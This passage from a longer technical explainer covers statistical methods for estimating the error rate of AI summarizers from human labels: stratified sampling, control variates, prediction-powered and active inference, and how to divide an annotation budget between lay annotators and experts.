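With 85, 75 and 40 labels, the standard error falls to 1.6 points. A simple random sample would need about 437 labels to be that precise, and about 321 to match the precision of the proportional division.

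The evaluator must weight the results because the sample over-represents uncertain and flagged claims. On average, people would find 1.7 errors among the 85 confident claims, 18.75 among the 75 uncertain ones and 28 among the 40 flagged ones. Dividing the total of 48.45 by 200 gives 24.2%, almost twice the true rate. Weighting each stratum's error rate by its share of all claims gives 0.7 × 2% + 0.2 × 25% + 0.1 × 70% = 13.4%.

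These figures assume that claims are independent. Errors often cluster, for example when a summary confuses two people throughout, and several claims from one summary then provide less information than the same number from different summaries. The figures also assume that human labels are always correct. If annotators missed a quarter of all errors and raised no false alarms, the estimates from the random and weighted stratified samples would all average about 10%, and the standard error would not reflect the missed errors. The formulas also omit the finite-population correction, which accounts for the sample of 200 covering a tenth of the batch. Including it would lower the three standard errors slightly, to 2.3, 1.8 and 1.5 points. Omitting it is more cautious if the batch is meant to represent everything the system will write.

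Proportional allocation requires only the size of each stratum, whereas Neyman allocation also requires its error rate, which the evaluator is trying to estimate.

### Correcting the estimate with automatic scores

Automatic scores can also help after people have labelled a random sample. If the sampled claims happen to have worse scores than the batch as a whole, the sample's error rate is probably too high, and the evaluator can adjust it downwards. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) does this with a standard statistical tool called a control variate, a quantity with a known average that is correlated with the one being estimated.

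Let f be the average judgment that many annotators would give an item. Individual human judgments vary because items differ in quality, with variance σ_f², and because annotators disagree about the same item, with variance σ_a². The plain average of n judgments has variance (σ_f² + σ_a²) / n.

Let g be the automatic score, rescaled so that over the whole batch its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The corrected estimate is the average of y − αg over the sampled items. Because g averages zero over the batch, subtracting αg doesn't change the expected result for any fixed α. It does change the variance, which becomes

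(σ_f² − 2α × Cov(f, g) + α² + σ_a²) / n

This is smallest when α equals Cov(f, g), the covariance of human and automatic scores. If ρ is their correlation, that covariance is ρσ_f, and the variance comes to (σ_f²(1 − ρ²) + σ_a²) / n. Writing γ for σ_a² / σ_f², the noise in human judgments relative to real differences in quality, and dividing the old variance by the new one gives

gain = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

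With a gain of 2, half as many judgments give the same precision. The share of judgments saved is ρ² / (1 + γ). Chaganty and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator using the same scores has a lower worst-case variance.

In the 2,000-claim example, suppose the checker's score for each claim equals its stratum's true error rate. The score's correlation with the human labels is then about 0.61, so ρ² is 0.378. With noiseless labels, γ is 0 and the gain is 1 / 0.622, or 1.61, which means 38% fewer labels are needed. If annotators' noise were as large as the real differences, γ would be 1 and the gain would be 2 / 1.622, or 1.23, which means 19% fewer labels. At that noise level, a perfectly correlated score would reduce the number of labels by only half.

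With noiseless labels, the corrected random sample has a standard error of 1.9 points, the same as proportional sampling from the strata. Both methods remove the error that comes from drawing too many or too few claims of each kind. Stratification prevents the imbalance, and the control variate corrects for it after the draw.

The savings in practice were small. Chaganty and colleagues used about 10,000 human judgments of summaries and of answers to questions, and measured gains of 1.08 to 1.15, which lower costs by 7 to 13%. The automatic measures they used were weak and mostly based on word overlap. For one question-answering system, the correlation with human judgments was only 0.31. Annotators also disagreed a lot, with γ between 0.36 and 1.23.

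Their results for summaries measure language quality rather than faithfulness, because crowdworkers rated fluency, redundancy and overall quality, or edited the text to improve it. The question-answering results are closer to faithfulness, because workers judged whether passages supported each answer. Faithfulness checkers may correlate better with human labels than word overlap did, but under the formula, noisy annotation would still limit the saving.

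Better questions can reduce the noise. Asking workers to edit a summary instead of rating it cut γ from 1.00 to 0.36 but raised the cost from about $0.15 to $0.40 a summary. At those prices, the formula implies that editing would achieve the same relative precision for less money only if the automatic score correlated almost perfectly with the human score.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the same idea into a general framework. It gives valid confidence intervals for averages, medians and regression coefficients without any assumption about how good the predictions are. For an error rate, the estimate is

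rate according to the checker on all claims + average of (human label − checker's label) on the sampled claims

Suppose the checker counts only the 200 flagged claims, 10% of the batch, as errors. A random sample of 200 claims would contain, on average, 12.8 errors that the checker missed and 6 claims that it wrongly flagged. The difference is 6.8 in 200, or 3.4 percentage points, which raises the estimated error rate from 10% to 13.4%. The standard error is 2.2 points, slightly lower than the 2.4 points from human labels alone.

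A poor checker can make this estimate less precise than using no checker. Suppose a batch has a 10% error rate, and the checker catches 90% of the errors but also flags 40% of the correct claims. With 200 labels, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 2.1 for the human labels alone. The follow-up method *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the predictions by a weight chosen from the data. A weight of 0 ignores the checker, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. In this example the best weight is about 0.18, which reduces the standard error to 2.0 points.

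Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied the weighted version to comparisons between machine translation systems. With the best weight, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between human and automatic scores, if unlabelled items greatly outnumber labelled ones. When comparing two systems, the relevant correlation is between the difference in their human scores and the difference in their automatic scores on the same inputs. A checker that separates easy texts from hard ones well may therefore save few labels if its scores don't show which system did better on a given text. Because the correlation is squared, even a score that tends to fall as human scores rise can save labels.

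### Labelling where the checker is unsure

Prediction-powered inference, in its basic form, gives every claim the same chance of a human label. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, raise that chance where the checker is likely to be wrong. If the checker puts a claim's probability of being supported at 0.5, the claim is 25 times as likely to go to a person as one at 0.98. The estimate is the average, over all claims, of

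f + (y − f) × ξ / π

Here f is the checker's prediction, y is the human label, π is the claim's chance of selection, and ξ is 1 if a person labels the claim and 0 otherwise. Dividing by π makes up for the unequal chances of selection. A correction is multiplied by 2 if the claim had a 50% chance and by 20 if it had a 5% chance, because it also represents similar claims that nobody labelled. When every claim has the same chance, the formula reduces to ordinary prediction-powered inference.

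In experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, Zrnic and Candès needed fewer labels than classical methods, with a saving of more than 80% in the best case. But the method depends on the checker having low confidence where it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the checker's confidence in an unsupported claim is so high that the claim has only a 1% chance of selection. If it is selected, its correction counts 100 times and adds about 5 percentage points to the estimated error rate of a 2,000-claim batch. If not, the error goes uncounted. The estimate is still right on average, but a single estimate can be far off.

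*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) moves the selection probabilities part of the way back towards equal when the uncertainty scores are unreliable. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, learn a labelling rule from the data instead of assuming that the chance of selection should follow the checker's stated uncertainty.

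Evaluators can also learn how difficult each kind of item is while they label. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a version of Neyman allocation that also accounts for the cost of each label and updates as results come in. Compared with an equal division, it needed up to 22.7% fewer labels on synthetic data but only 4.5% fewer in a real survey with 68 tasks. For many evaluators, a 4.5% reduction wouldn't justify a more complicated procedure.

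### How much each method adds

All these methods draw on the same automatic scores, so their savings can overlap. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured what each one adds to the others, using four collections in which people had already judged every item. Three record which of two chatbot responses people preferred. The fourth, AttributedQA, contains answers from 19 systems to the same 1,000 questions, with labels for whether the cited evidence supports each answer, which is close to a judgment of faithfulness. The researchers hid the human labels, let each procedure reveal about a quarter of them, and compared its estimate with the result from the full set.

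Their baseline was proportional sampling. They sorted items by automatic score, cut the list into ten bins of about equal size and sampled the same share of each. Where a dataset had natural groups, such as coding questions, they did this within each group. The estimate was the weighted average of the human labels alone.

Sampling without score bins gave 7 to 62% more squared error than sampling with them on the preference data, and almost three times as much for one AttributedQA system. The advantage of the bins disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores to make them uninformative.

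Correction added very little once the scores were binned. Liu and colleagues calculated the best possible fixed linear correction from the complete human labels, which no real evaluator would have, and it reduced squared error by only another 1.00 to 5.27%. With a budget of 200 labels, that is equivalent to 2 to 11 labels. Corrections fitted to the revealed labels did worse, and on the preference data the most stable version slightly increased the error. Without score bins, fitted corrections reduced squared error by up to 38%. The bins had already captured most of the useful information in the scores, as the strata do in the 2,000-claim example.

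### Unequal allocation

Giving some bins more labels than others had much larger effects. Liu and colleagues predicted how much the human labels in each bin would vary from the automatic scores, and divided the labels among the bins accordingly. On AttributedQA, this lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

The largest reduction came from a system whose five lowest-scoring bins contained no variation, so labels were more useful in other bins. The largest increase came from a system whose top bin had scores close to 1, although people found only 77% of its answers supported. The high scores implied that labeling that bin would add almost no information, so the rule cut its labels from 25 to 5.

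The same mistake could happen in the 2,000-claim example. Suppose the checker's scores imply that only 0.1% of the confident claims are errors, when the real figure is 2%. Neyman allocation would then give the strata 29, 112 and 59 labels, and the standard error would be 2.1 points, worse than the 1.9 points from proportional allocation.

Overconfidence in the automatic probabilities seems to be the main danger. Making them more extreme raised squared error in 26 of 27 comparisons, and making them less extreme lowered it in 20. An evaluator who wants unequal quotas could therefore start from proportional ones and move only part of the way.

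A pilot round of human labels can show which bins vary, but it uses part of the labeling budget. Liu and colleagues used about a fifth of their labels for the pilot. For all 19 systems on AttributedQA, quotas learned from the pilot did worse than quotas based only on scores. Averaging the two quotas did better than using scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of the eight preference comparisons.

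The active methods compare less favorably with this baseline than with random sampling. The robust version had a lower squared error than its own uniform-sampling control for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the proportional bins for only four. It also went over its label budget in about 48% of runs, because it controls only the expected number of labels.

These results come from a few datasets, and the AttributedQA scores date from 2022. A current checker might separate good answers from bad ones better or be less overconfident, which would change the figures. The researchers recommend starting with five to ten score bins, proportional quotas fixed in advance and a weighted average of the human labels. Fewer bins are better when there are few labels. With 100 labels on one preference dataset, ten bins in each of four groups left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each, and five bins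 gave a better estimate.

### Intervals that are too narrow

An estimate can be accurate on average and still have a misleading confidence interval. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. When Liu and colleagues combined pilot and later labels under the averaged quotas, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88.09 to 93.54% of the time, depending on the system. With quotas learned from the pilot alone, the range was 75.24 to 91.22%.

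Part of the problem is bias, which arises when a pilot finds no errors in a bin. The bin then looks uniform and gets few further labels, so the lucky pilot result keeps a large influence on the final average. Another way of combining the labels removed this bias, but its intervals still covered the true value only 84.97 to 92.99% of the time. The estimated variance was too small in most samples and was right on average only because a few values were very large.

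Fixed quotas avoid the bias but can still produce intervals that are too narrow, because errors are rare in some strata. In the 2,000-claim example with Neyman quotas, people would find no errors among the 85 confident claims they checked a little over one time in six. The usual formula would then give that stratum zero variance, and the reported standard error would be about 1.2 points instead of 1.6. The estimated error rate would also be too low, because it would include none of the stratum's 28 errors. An evaluator who finds no errors in a large stratum should use an interval designed for rare events or merge the stratum with a neighbouring one.

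### Estimating rates and ranking systems

Many evaluations aim to choose the best system, and the most accurate individual estimates don't always lead to the best choice. With 250 labels per system on AttributedQA, score-based unequal quotas gave more accurate estimates than proportional quotas for 13 of the 19 systems. But they led to the correct choice of best system in 97.21% of trials, compared with 99.07% for proportional quotas. With 100 labels per system, they led to the wrong choice in 14.21% of trials, compared with 10.10% for proportional quotas.

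Ranking depends on the error in the difference between two estimates:

variance of difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

If people judge two systems on the same questions, a sample that happens to contain hard questions lowers both scores, and much of the error cancels in the difference between them. Unequal quotas tend to select different questions for different systems, so less of the error cancels. Liu and colleagues found that this loss of covariance accounted for about 80% of the increase in the average variance of the differences. But for the winner and its two closest rivals, the main cause was less accurate estimates of each system's own score.

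The better sampling plan also depends on how ranking quality is measured. Score-based quotas that included a pilot ordered slightly more pairs of systems correctly than the proportional baseline, but identified the best system slightly less often. An evaluator comparing summarizers should therefore test a sampling plan on the decision it has to support, and should also use the same source documents for all the summarizers where possible.

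### Several checkers with different prices

An evaluator may have a cheap checker that is often wrong and an expensive one that is wrong less often. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) works out in advance how many items to send to people and to each model within a fixed budget. In one experiment, the choices were human labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another experiment stopped a model's reasoning at several lengths and treated the results as separate judges. An evaluator who pays for a long answer then gets the shorter ones at little extra cost.

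In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) predict how large an error each checker is likely to make on each item. They use these predictions to choose which checkers to run on that item and how likely it should be to get a human label. A short, simple discharge summary might go only to the cheap checker, while a long one might go to both and probably to a person as well.

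Across 47 combinations of dataset, prices and budget, its confidence intervals were about 20% narrower on average than those from spending the whole budget on human labels. Since an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, this is equivalent to saving roughly a third of the labels. Active inference with the expensive checker alone gave intervals 12.8% narrower. Basic prediction-powered inference with the cheap checker gave intervals 5.3% wider, so paying for a checker can lose more precision than its predictions add.

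Only one of the four tasks involved summaries. A language model wrote the section of hospital discharge summaries that lists laboratory results on admission, and two other models judged whether each section matched the patient's record. The researchers deliberately altered some of the records, and this determined the labels. No clinician reviewed the summaries, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on the model's own mistakes or when annotators disagree. The budget also excluded the labels used to set up the method. Someone who evaluates a system once would need to collect those too, while a hospital that monitors the same system every month could reuse them.

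### Why people have to keep sampling

A better automatic judge lowers the amount of random sampling for human checks needed to reach a given precision, but only a judge that reproduced every individual human answer would let an evaluator stop sampling the cases it handles well. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, studied this problem for public leaderboards, where people compare answers from two models and the site chooses which pairs to show. They proved that if human preferences are noisy and the chance of showing a particular pair falls to zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can have an error that shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the total number of comparisons. The estimate may still become accurate eventually, but more slowly.

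The calculation also has to account for each item's chance of being selected, which the unweighted average of 24.2% in the 2,000-claim example did not. In a simulation, Sargent and colleagues mostly showed pairs of the five highest-rated models and chose a pair at random 10% of the time. Without weights for unequal selection, the worst of the 90% confidence intervals for differences between models contained the true difference in 40% of trials with simulated human labels alone, and in none with *PPI++*. With weights, the worst interval from their own method contained it in 88% of trials, and the method's squared error was 36% lower than that of weighted labels without a judge. The simulated human preferences came from another model's scores, so real annotators might behave less regularly.

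The theorem concerns comparisons between models, but faithfulness evaluation has a similar problem. If the evaluator of the 2,000 claims stopped sampling the confident stratum and counted all its claims as correct, the evaluation would need 85 fewer labels, but the estimate would average 12.0% instead of 13.4%. More seriously, the estimate would stay the same however many errors a new summarizer added to that stratum.

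## Dividing a budget among summaries, claims and annotators

Every evaluation has a running cost because people have to keep labelling random samples. A fixed budget can pay for more summaries, more claims from each summary, more opinions on each claim, or better-qualified annotators. The best division depends on how much each judgment costs and how much uncertainty it removes.

### What one judgment costs

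Dentan and colleagues found that people could judge about 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) report about three minutes per judgment. Both teams had people check claims from language models' answers to factual questions, but the checking tasks were quite different.

Dentan and colleagues' answers averaged about 25 tokens, and their claims were short fragments of those answers. The annotators usually needed only one Wikipedia page per question and labelled claims as correct or incorrect. Niwa and colleagues' annotators read a full answer with about 11 claims and then checked up to ten web pages per claim. They could stop once they found decisive evidence, but 29% of the claims ended up labelled as not settled by the pages. They also rated each claim's importance and recorded the web address and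 a quotation. The researchers left out PDFs because reading dozens of pages for one claim would have cost too much.

| Study | What annotators read | Average or typical time per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Dentan and colleagues | Short answer and usually one Wikipedia page | 10 seconds |
| Krishna and colleagues | Story of about 5,000 words | 41 seconds, or 116 for the first five clauses |
| Chung and colleagues | A patient's hospital notes | Nearly 2.5 minutes |
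| Niwa and colleagues | Full answer and up to ten web pages | 3 minutes |

Kim and colleagues recruited people who had already read the novels, but checking each claim still took them over five minutes and cost about $1.65.

Pay varies as much as speed. Krishna and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $20 an hour, so a 41-second judgment cost about $0.20. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) reports $25 an hour for the annotators of RAGTruth, a dataset with marked hallucinations. Niwa and colleagues paid an annotation company $2.50 per judgment, or about $50 per hour of work. Three people judged each claim, so each claim cost $7.50.

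A low price per label can be misleading if many of the labels are unusable. Schmidtová and colleagues spent nearly £800, including pilot studies, to have two people annotate each of 496 hotel highlights, or about £0.80 per annotation. But only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks, so if all annotators did equal shares of the work, each usable annotation cost about £3.40.

### One opinion per claim

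Suppose an evaluator can afford B labels and collects k labels for each claim, which covers B/k claims. As before, σ_f² is the variation between claims and σ_a² is the variation between annotators judging the same claim. Averaging k opinions gives each claim's score a variance of σ_f² + σ_a²/k. Averaging those scores over B/k claims gives

variance of the mean = (σ_f² + σ_a²/k) / (B/k) = (kσ_f² + σ_a²) / B

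With a fixed budget of B labels and k annotators per claim, annotator noise adds σ_a²/B to the variance of the estimated mean, whatever the value of k. The variance from differences between claims grows with k, because using more annotators per claim leaves fewer claims in the sample. One annotator per claim is therefore best for estimating a mean.

When crowdworkers judged whether answers were correct, Chaganty and colleagues measured a variance of 0.15 between answers (σ_f²) and 0.14 between annotators judging the same answer (σ_a²). With those values, collecting one opinion on each of 600 answers gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Using the same 600 labels to collect three opinions on each of 200 answers gives 3.1 points. Reaching 2.2 points with three opinions per answer would take about 1,200 labels.

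Experiments on how to rank systems support the same conclusion. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had three professional translators judge each machine translation of 181 documents. They then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They counted a ranking as stable if a repeat of the study preserved the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly. One rating per translation gave more stable rankings than two ratings per translation on half as many documents.

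*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) also found that, for the same number of judgments, evaluations detected differences between systems more often when each annotator had a separate set of documents than when several annotators shared documents. The judgments were ratings of summaries for coherence and repetition.

A study that collects one label per claim can still divide the claims among many annotators. Some annotators are stricter than others or prefer a particular system, and more labels from the same few people won't remove those differences. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* simulated studies of 100 documents in which all the systems were equally good. When only three annotators did all the work, standard significance tests found a difference between systems in about 40% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. The paper recommends using a statistical model that accounts for annotators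 and documents, or averaging the scores into independent groups before testing.

### Errors that extra opinions can and can't correct

The variance formula treats the average opinion of many annotators as the right answer. If annotators make random mistakes, however, an estimate based on one label per claim can be precise but wrong. Suppose 10% of claims are unsupported and each annotator independently mislabels 10% of claims of either kind. Single labels would put the share of unsupported claims at 18%, because more supported claims would be mislabeled than unsupported ones. A majority vote of three annotators would lower the estimate to about 12%.

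A cheaper remedy is to measure the slips with test claims whose answers are known, and then correct the single-label rate:

corrected rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The corrected rate here is (18% − 10%) / (90% − 10%), or 10%. The correction widens the confidence interval by a quarter, even if the 90% and 10% rates are known exactly. It works only if the test claims are as difficult as the real ones.

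Adding claims or annotators will not correct for errors that everyone misses. If all annotators overlook the same quarter of errors, a true error rate of 10% appears as 7.5% whether one person or ten judge each claim. This happened in the StorySumm project, where annotators agreed closely but missed many errors.

Extra annotators are more useful when the label of each claim matters, as in a benchmark or a set of medical notes that someone will correct. Niwa and colleagues used three annotators per claim for their benchmark. If one annotator found evidence for or against a claim and the other two found none, the researchers kept the label backed by evidence, even though it was in the minority. This makes sense for searches, since one person can find a passage that two others missed. But it also lets one person's misreading of a passage override two correct verdicts, so an evaluator using the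 rule should have someone check the quotation.

### When opinion itself is the subject

Some evaluations try to measure how opinion divides on each item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied this in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, using ratings of whether online comments were toxic or offensive. They simulated two models, one slightly worse than the other at reproducing human ratings, and counted how many ratings it took to tell them apart. Five to ten ratings per item were often not enough, and with a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could be better than rating more items.

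This differs from the result for a mean because of how the models were scored. One measure was the absolute gap between a model's average rating and people's average rating on each item. Noise in either average tends to widen this gap, so the noise doesn't cancel out across items. When Homan and colleagues instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human ratings, more items with fewer ratings worked better. The two datasets they describe in most detail had only five ratings per item, so the results for 100 depend on assumptions about what further raters would have said.

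Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used data that included 350 chatbot conversations, each judged for safety by all 123 raters. On these conversations, measures that compare the full spread of opinion worked best with 40 to 100 raters per item. On a set of toxicity ratings, measures based on the most common label often needed only one rater per item. Comparing accuracy on the toxicity data required 2,500 labels, up from 500, when the analysis tracked which ratings came from the same people.

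Most faithfulness claims don't need many annotators, because checking the source settles them. For a sentence like the one about Nicklaus's green jackets, an evaluator might want to know what share of readers would accept it. If opinion is evenly split, estimating that share to within ten percentage points takes about 96 annotators. With five annotators, the margin is about 44 points. Writing a rule about outside knowledge and having one person apply it is usually cheaper.

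### How many claims to judge in each summary

An annotator who has read a long source can judge a second claim from the same summary with little extra work. But errors cluster within summaries, so the second claim adds less information than one from a new summary would.

To test how much of a long summary people need to judge, Krishna and colleagues took their complete clause labels and kept only a random part of each summary, with a different selection for each annotator. Scores based on half the clauses had a Kendall correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores, so roughly nine in ten pairs of summaries stayed in the same order. The spread between annotators' scores grew by 30 to 40%, close to the 41% increase in standard error expected from halving the number of independent labels.

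On biomedical articles, judging 30% or less of each summary gave a wider spread than rating the summary as a whole. Krishna and colleagues also warn that partial annotation may miss problems in summaries with few errors. They weren't worried about this in 2023 because the systems they studied made plenty of errors. It matters more for current systems, because if a summary has one unsupported claim, judging a random half of its claims will miss it half the time. Partial annotation therefore works for estimating an error rate but not for clearing individual summaries for use.

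The best number of claims per summary follows from the costs. Let D be the cost of reading a source, c the cost of judging a claim and m the number of claims judged per summary. A total budget T then pays for T / (D + mc) summaries. Let r be the correlation between the labels of two claims in the same summary, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if every claim in a summary has the same label. If σ² is the variance of a single label, the variance of the estimated error rate is

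(σ² / T) × (D + mc) × (1 + (m − 1)r) / m

Judging more claims spreads the reading cost more thinly but adds more overlapping information. The variance is smallest when

m = √((D / c) × (1 − r) / r)

Survey statisticians use the same formula to decide how many people to interview in each village. If r = 0.1 and each claim takes one minute to judge, the formula gives √(30 × 9), or about 16 claims per summary, when reading takes 30 minutes, and √(3 × 9), or about 5, when it takes three. A short news summary may contain fewer than five claims, in which case the annotator should judge them all.

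The next table applies the formula to 40 hours of work, with 30 minutes of reading per source and a true error rate of 10%.

| Claims judged per summary | Summaries | Total claims | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 77 | 3.4 points |
| 4 | 70 | 280 | 2.0 points |
| 8 | 63 | 504 | 1.7 points |
| 16 | 52 | 832 | 1.6 points |
| 30 | 40 | 1,200 | 1.7 points |

Checking 8 claims per summary gives nearly the same precision as checking 30, or any number in between, so a rough estimate of r is enough. The costly mistake is to pay an annotator to read a long source and then ask about only one or two claims. A referral rule that picks scattered doubtful claims can easily lead to this.

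Judging the same number of claims from every summary can bias the estimated error rate if that rate varies with summary length. Suppose half the summaries have 10 claims, 5% of them unsupported, and half have 30 claims, 15% of them unsupported. The overall rate is 12.5%, but judging five claims from every summary would give 10% on average. Judging the same fraction of each summary's claims avoids this bias. *Optimal two-stage sampling for mean estimation in multilevel populations* (2020) considers instead selecting groups (here, summaries) with probability proportional to their size, then taking the same number from each selected group.

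When an evaluator compares systems, the same person should judge all the systems' summaries of a given source. This spreads the effort of reading the source over several summaries and prevents a strict annotator from penalizing only one system. Riley and colleagues found that this about doubled the chance of a stable ranking for English-to-German translation, compared with assigning translations freely.

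Evaluators can also end a comparison early if they plan for it in advance. In a simulation reported in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022), adding a halfway check that stopped comparisons unlikely to reach a clear result reduced the judgments needed from 2,300 to about 1,200.

### Many cheap labels or a few expert ones

Experts cost more, but how much more varies widely. For *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark for legal advice, one annotation service charged $7 an hour for undergraduates and $15 for people with master's degrees in law. Unell and colleagues assumed $500 an hour for a medical specialist.

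Cheap labels reduce random error, but they don't reduce a constant bias. If b is the lay annotators' bias and n is the number of labels, then

average squared error = b² + σ² / n

Suppose a lay label costs $0.50, an expert label costs $5, the true error rate is 10% and the experts are unbiased. For simplicity, the table assumes that all labels are independent and that σ² is the same for both groups.

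| Budget | Lay labels | Expert labels | Experts' standard error | Largest lay bias at which lay labels are still better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 200 | 20 | 6.7 points | 6.4 points |
| $1,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |
| $10,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |

Lay annotators who miss a quarter of the errors and raise no false alarms have a bias of 2.5 points. They are the better choice at $100 but not at $1,000. Bias matters more with a larger budget because the extra money reduces only the random error.

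Real biases can be far larger than this. Krishna and colleagues gave applicants a test in which half the clauses were wrong. Experienced Mechanical Turk workers got 62% right, and freelancers from Upwork with professional writing experience got 90%. If the Mechanical Turk workers were equally accurate on correct and incorrect clauses, they would report an error rate of about 40% when the true rate was 10%. Other groups miss too many errors, as the Mechanical Turk workers in the StorySumm project did.

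A constant bias matters less when comparing systems. If annotators miss a quarter of all errors, true rates of 10% and 6% appear as 7.5% and 4.5%, which narrows the gap but keeps the systems in the same order. The comparison becomes unreliable if the bias favours one system, for example because annotators are more willing to accept wording copied from the source.

An evaluator can also combine the two groups by having experts relabel a random part of the lay sample. The estimate is the error rate from the lay labels plus the average difference between expert and lay labels on the relabeled claims, the same correction that prediction-powered inference applies to an automatic checker. At the prices in the table, $1,000 buys 1,000 lay labels and expert labels for 100 of the same claims. If the lay annotators miss a quarter of the errors and make no other mistakes, the standard error is 1.8 points,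 lower than the 2.1 points from experts alone. If they miss a fifth of the errors and reject 5% of supported claims, the standard error rises to 2.6 points, and hiring only experts is the better choice.

### A plan for $5,000

Suppose a developer wants to know the error rate of a system that summarizes medical reports. The developer has 400 summaries with an average of 20 claims each, and the reports are about 5,000 words long. Trained lay annotators cost $20 an hour and physicians cost $150. Reading a report takes 20 minutes and judging a claim takes one minute.

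| Item | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scores | All 8,000 claims | $40 |
| Screening | 12 applicants for one hour each | $240 |
| Pilot | 10 summaries at 36 minutes each | $120 |
| Main sample | 150 summaries at 36 minutes each | $1,800 |
| Physicians' sample | 35 of the 150 summaries at 32 minutes each | $2,800 |
| Total | | $5,000 |

The budget leaves out the developer's own time, which includes writing the guidelines and test claims.

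1. **Recruit about eight annotators.** Six of Krishna and colleagues' nine applicants passed their screening test, which suggests that about eight of 12 would pass a similar one. The test should include subtle errors as well as changed names and numbers.
2. **Run the pilot.** The developer uses it to correct unclear guidelines, measure how long the work takes and make a rough estimate of r. If the guidelines change, the pilot labels don't count towards the result.
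3. **Draw the main sample.** The developer picks 150 summaries at random and selects 60% of the claims in each, an average of 12. Sorting a summary's claims by automatic score and taking them at regular intervals from a random start gives much of the benefit of stratified sampling. With r = 0.1, the formula suggests about 15 claims, but 12 gives almost the same precision for the money.
4. **Collect one lay label per claim.** Each annotator reads the report, judges the 12 claims without seeing the automatic scores, and judges two test claims mixed in with them. The last two minutes are for reading the whole summary and noting any misleading order or connection between claims.
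5. **Have physicians relabel a random part.** Two physicians share 35 of the summaries, chosen to include work by every annotator. They judge the same claims without seeing the lay labels.
6. **Calculate the rate.** If the lay annotators reject 7.5% of the 1,800 claims, and the physicians' rate on the 420 shared claims is 2.5 points higher than the lay rate, the estimate is 10%. The developer should calculate the standard error from differences between summaries, because claims within a summary aren't independent.

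If the lay annotators miss a quarter of the errors and make no other mistakes, the standard error is about 1.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 13%. Spending the whole $5,000 on physicians would give a standard error of about 1.6 points. The combined plan is only slightly better, and it would lose its advantage if physicians charged less than about $75 an hour.

It would also lose its advantage if the physicians disagreed with the lay annotators on more than about 4% of claims. The developer can have the physicians label ten of their 35 summaries early and switch the remaining money to physicians if the disagreement rate is clearly above 4%. Ten summaries contain only about 120 claims, so the developer couldn't tell from five or six disagreements whether the true rate is above that threshold.

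With only $500, the developer should leave out the physicians. Screening five applicants would cost $100, and the other $400 would pay for lay labels on 33 summaries. Assuming the same lay bias, the typical error would be about 3 points. If the $500 went to physicians instead, they could judge only six summaries, and the typical error would be about 5 points. The developer should report the result as the rate of errors that lay readers notice, because this plan doesn't measure the errors they miss.
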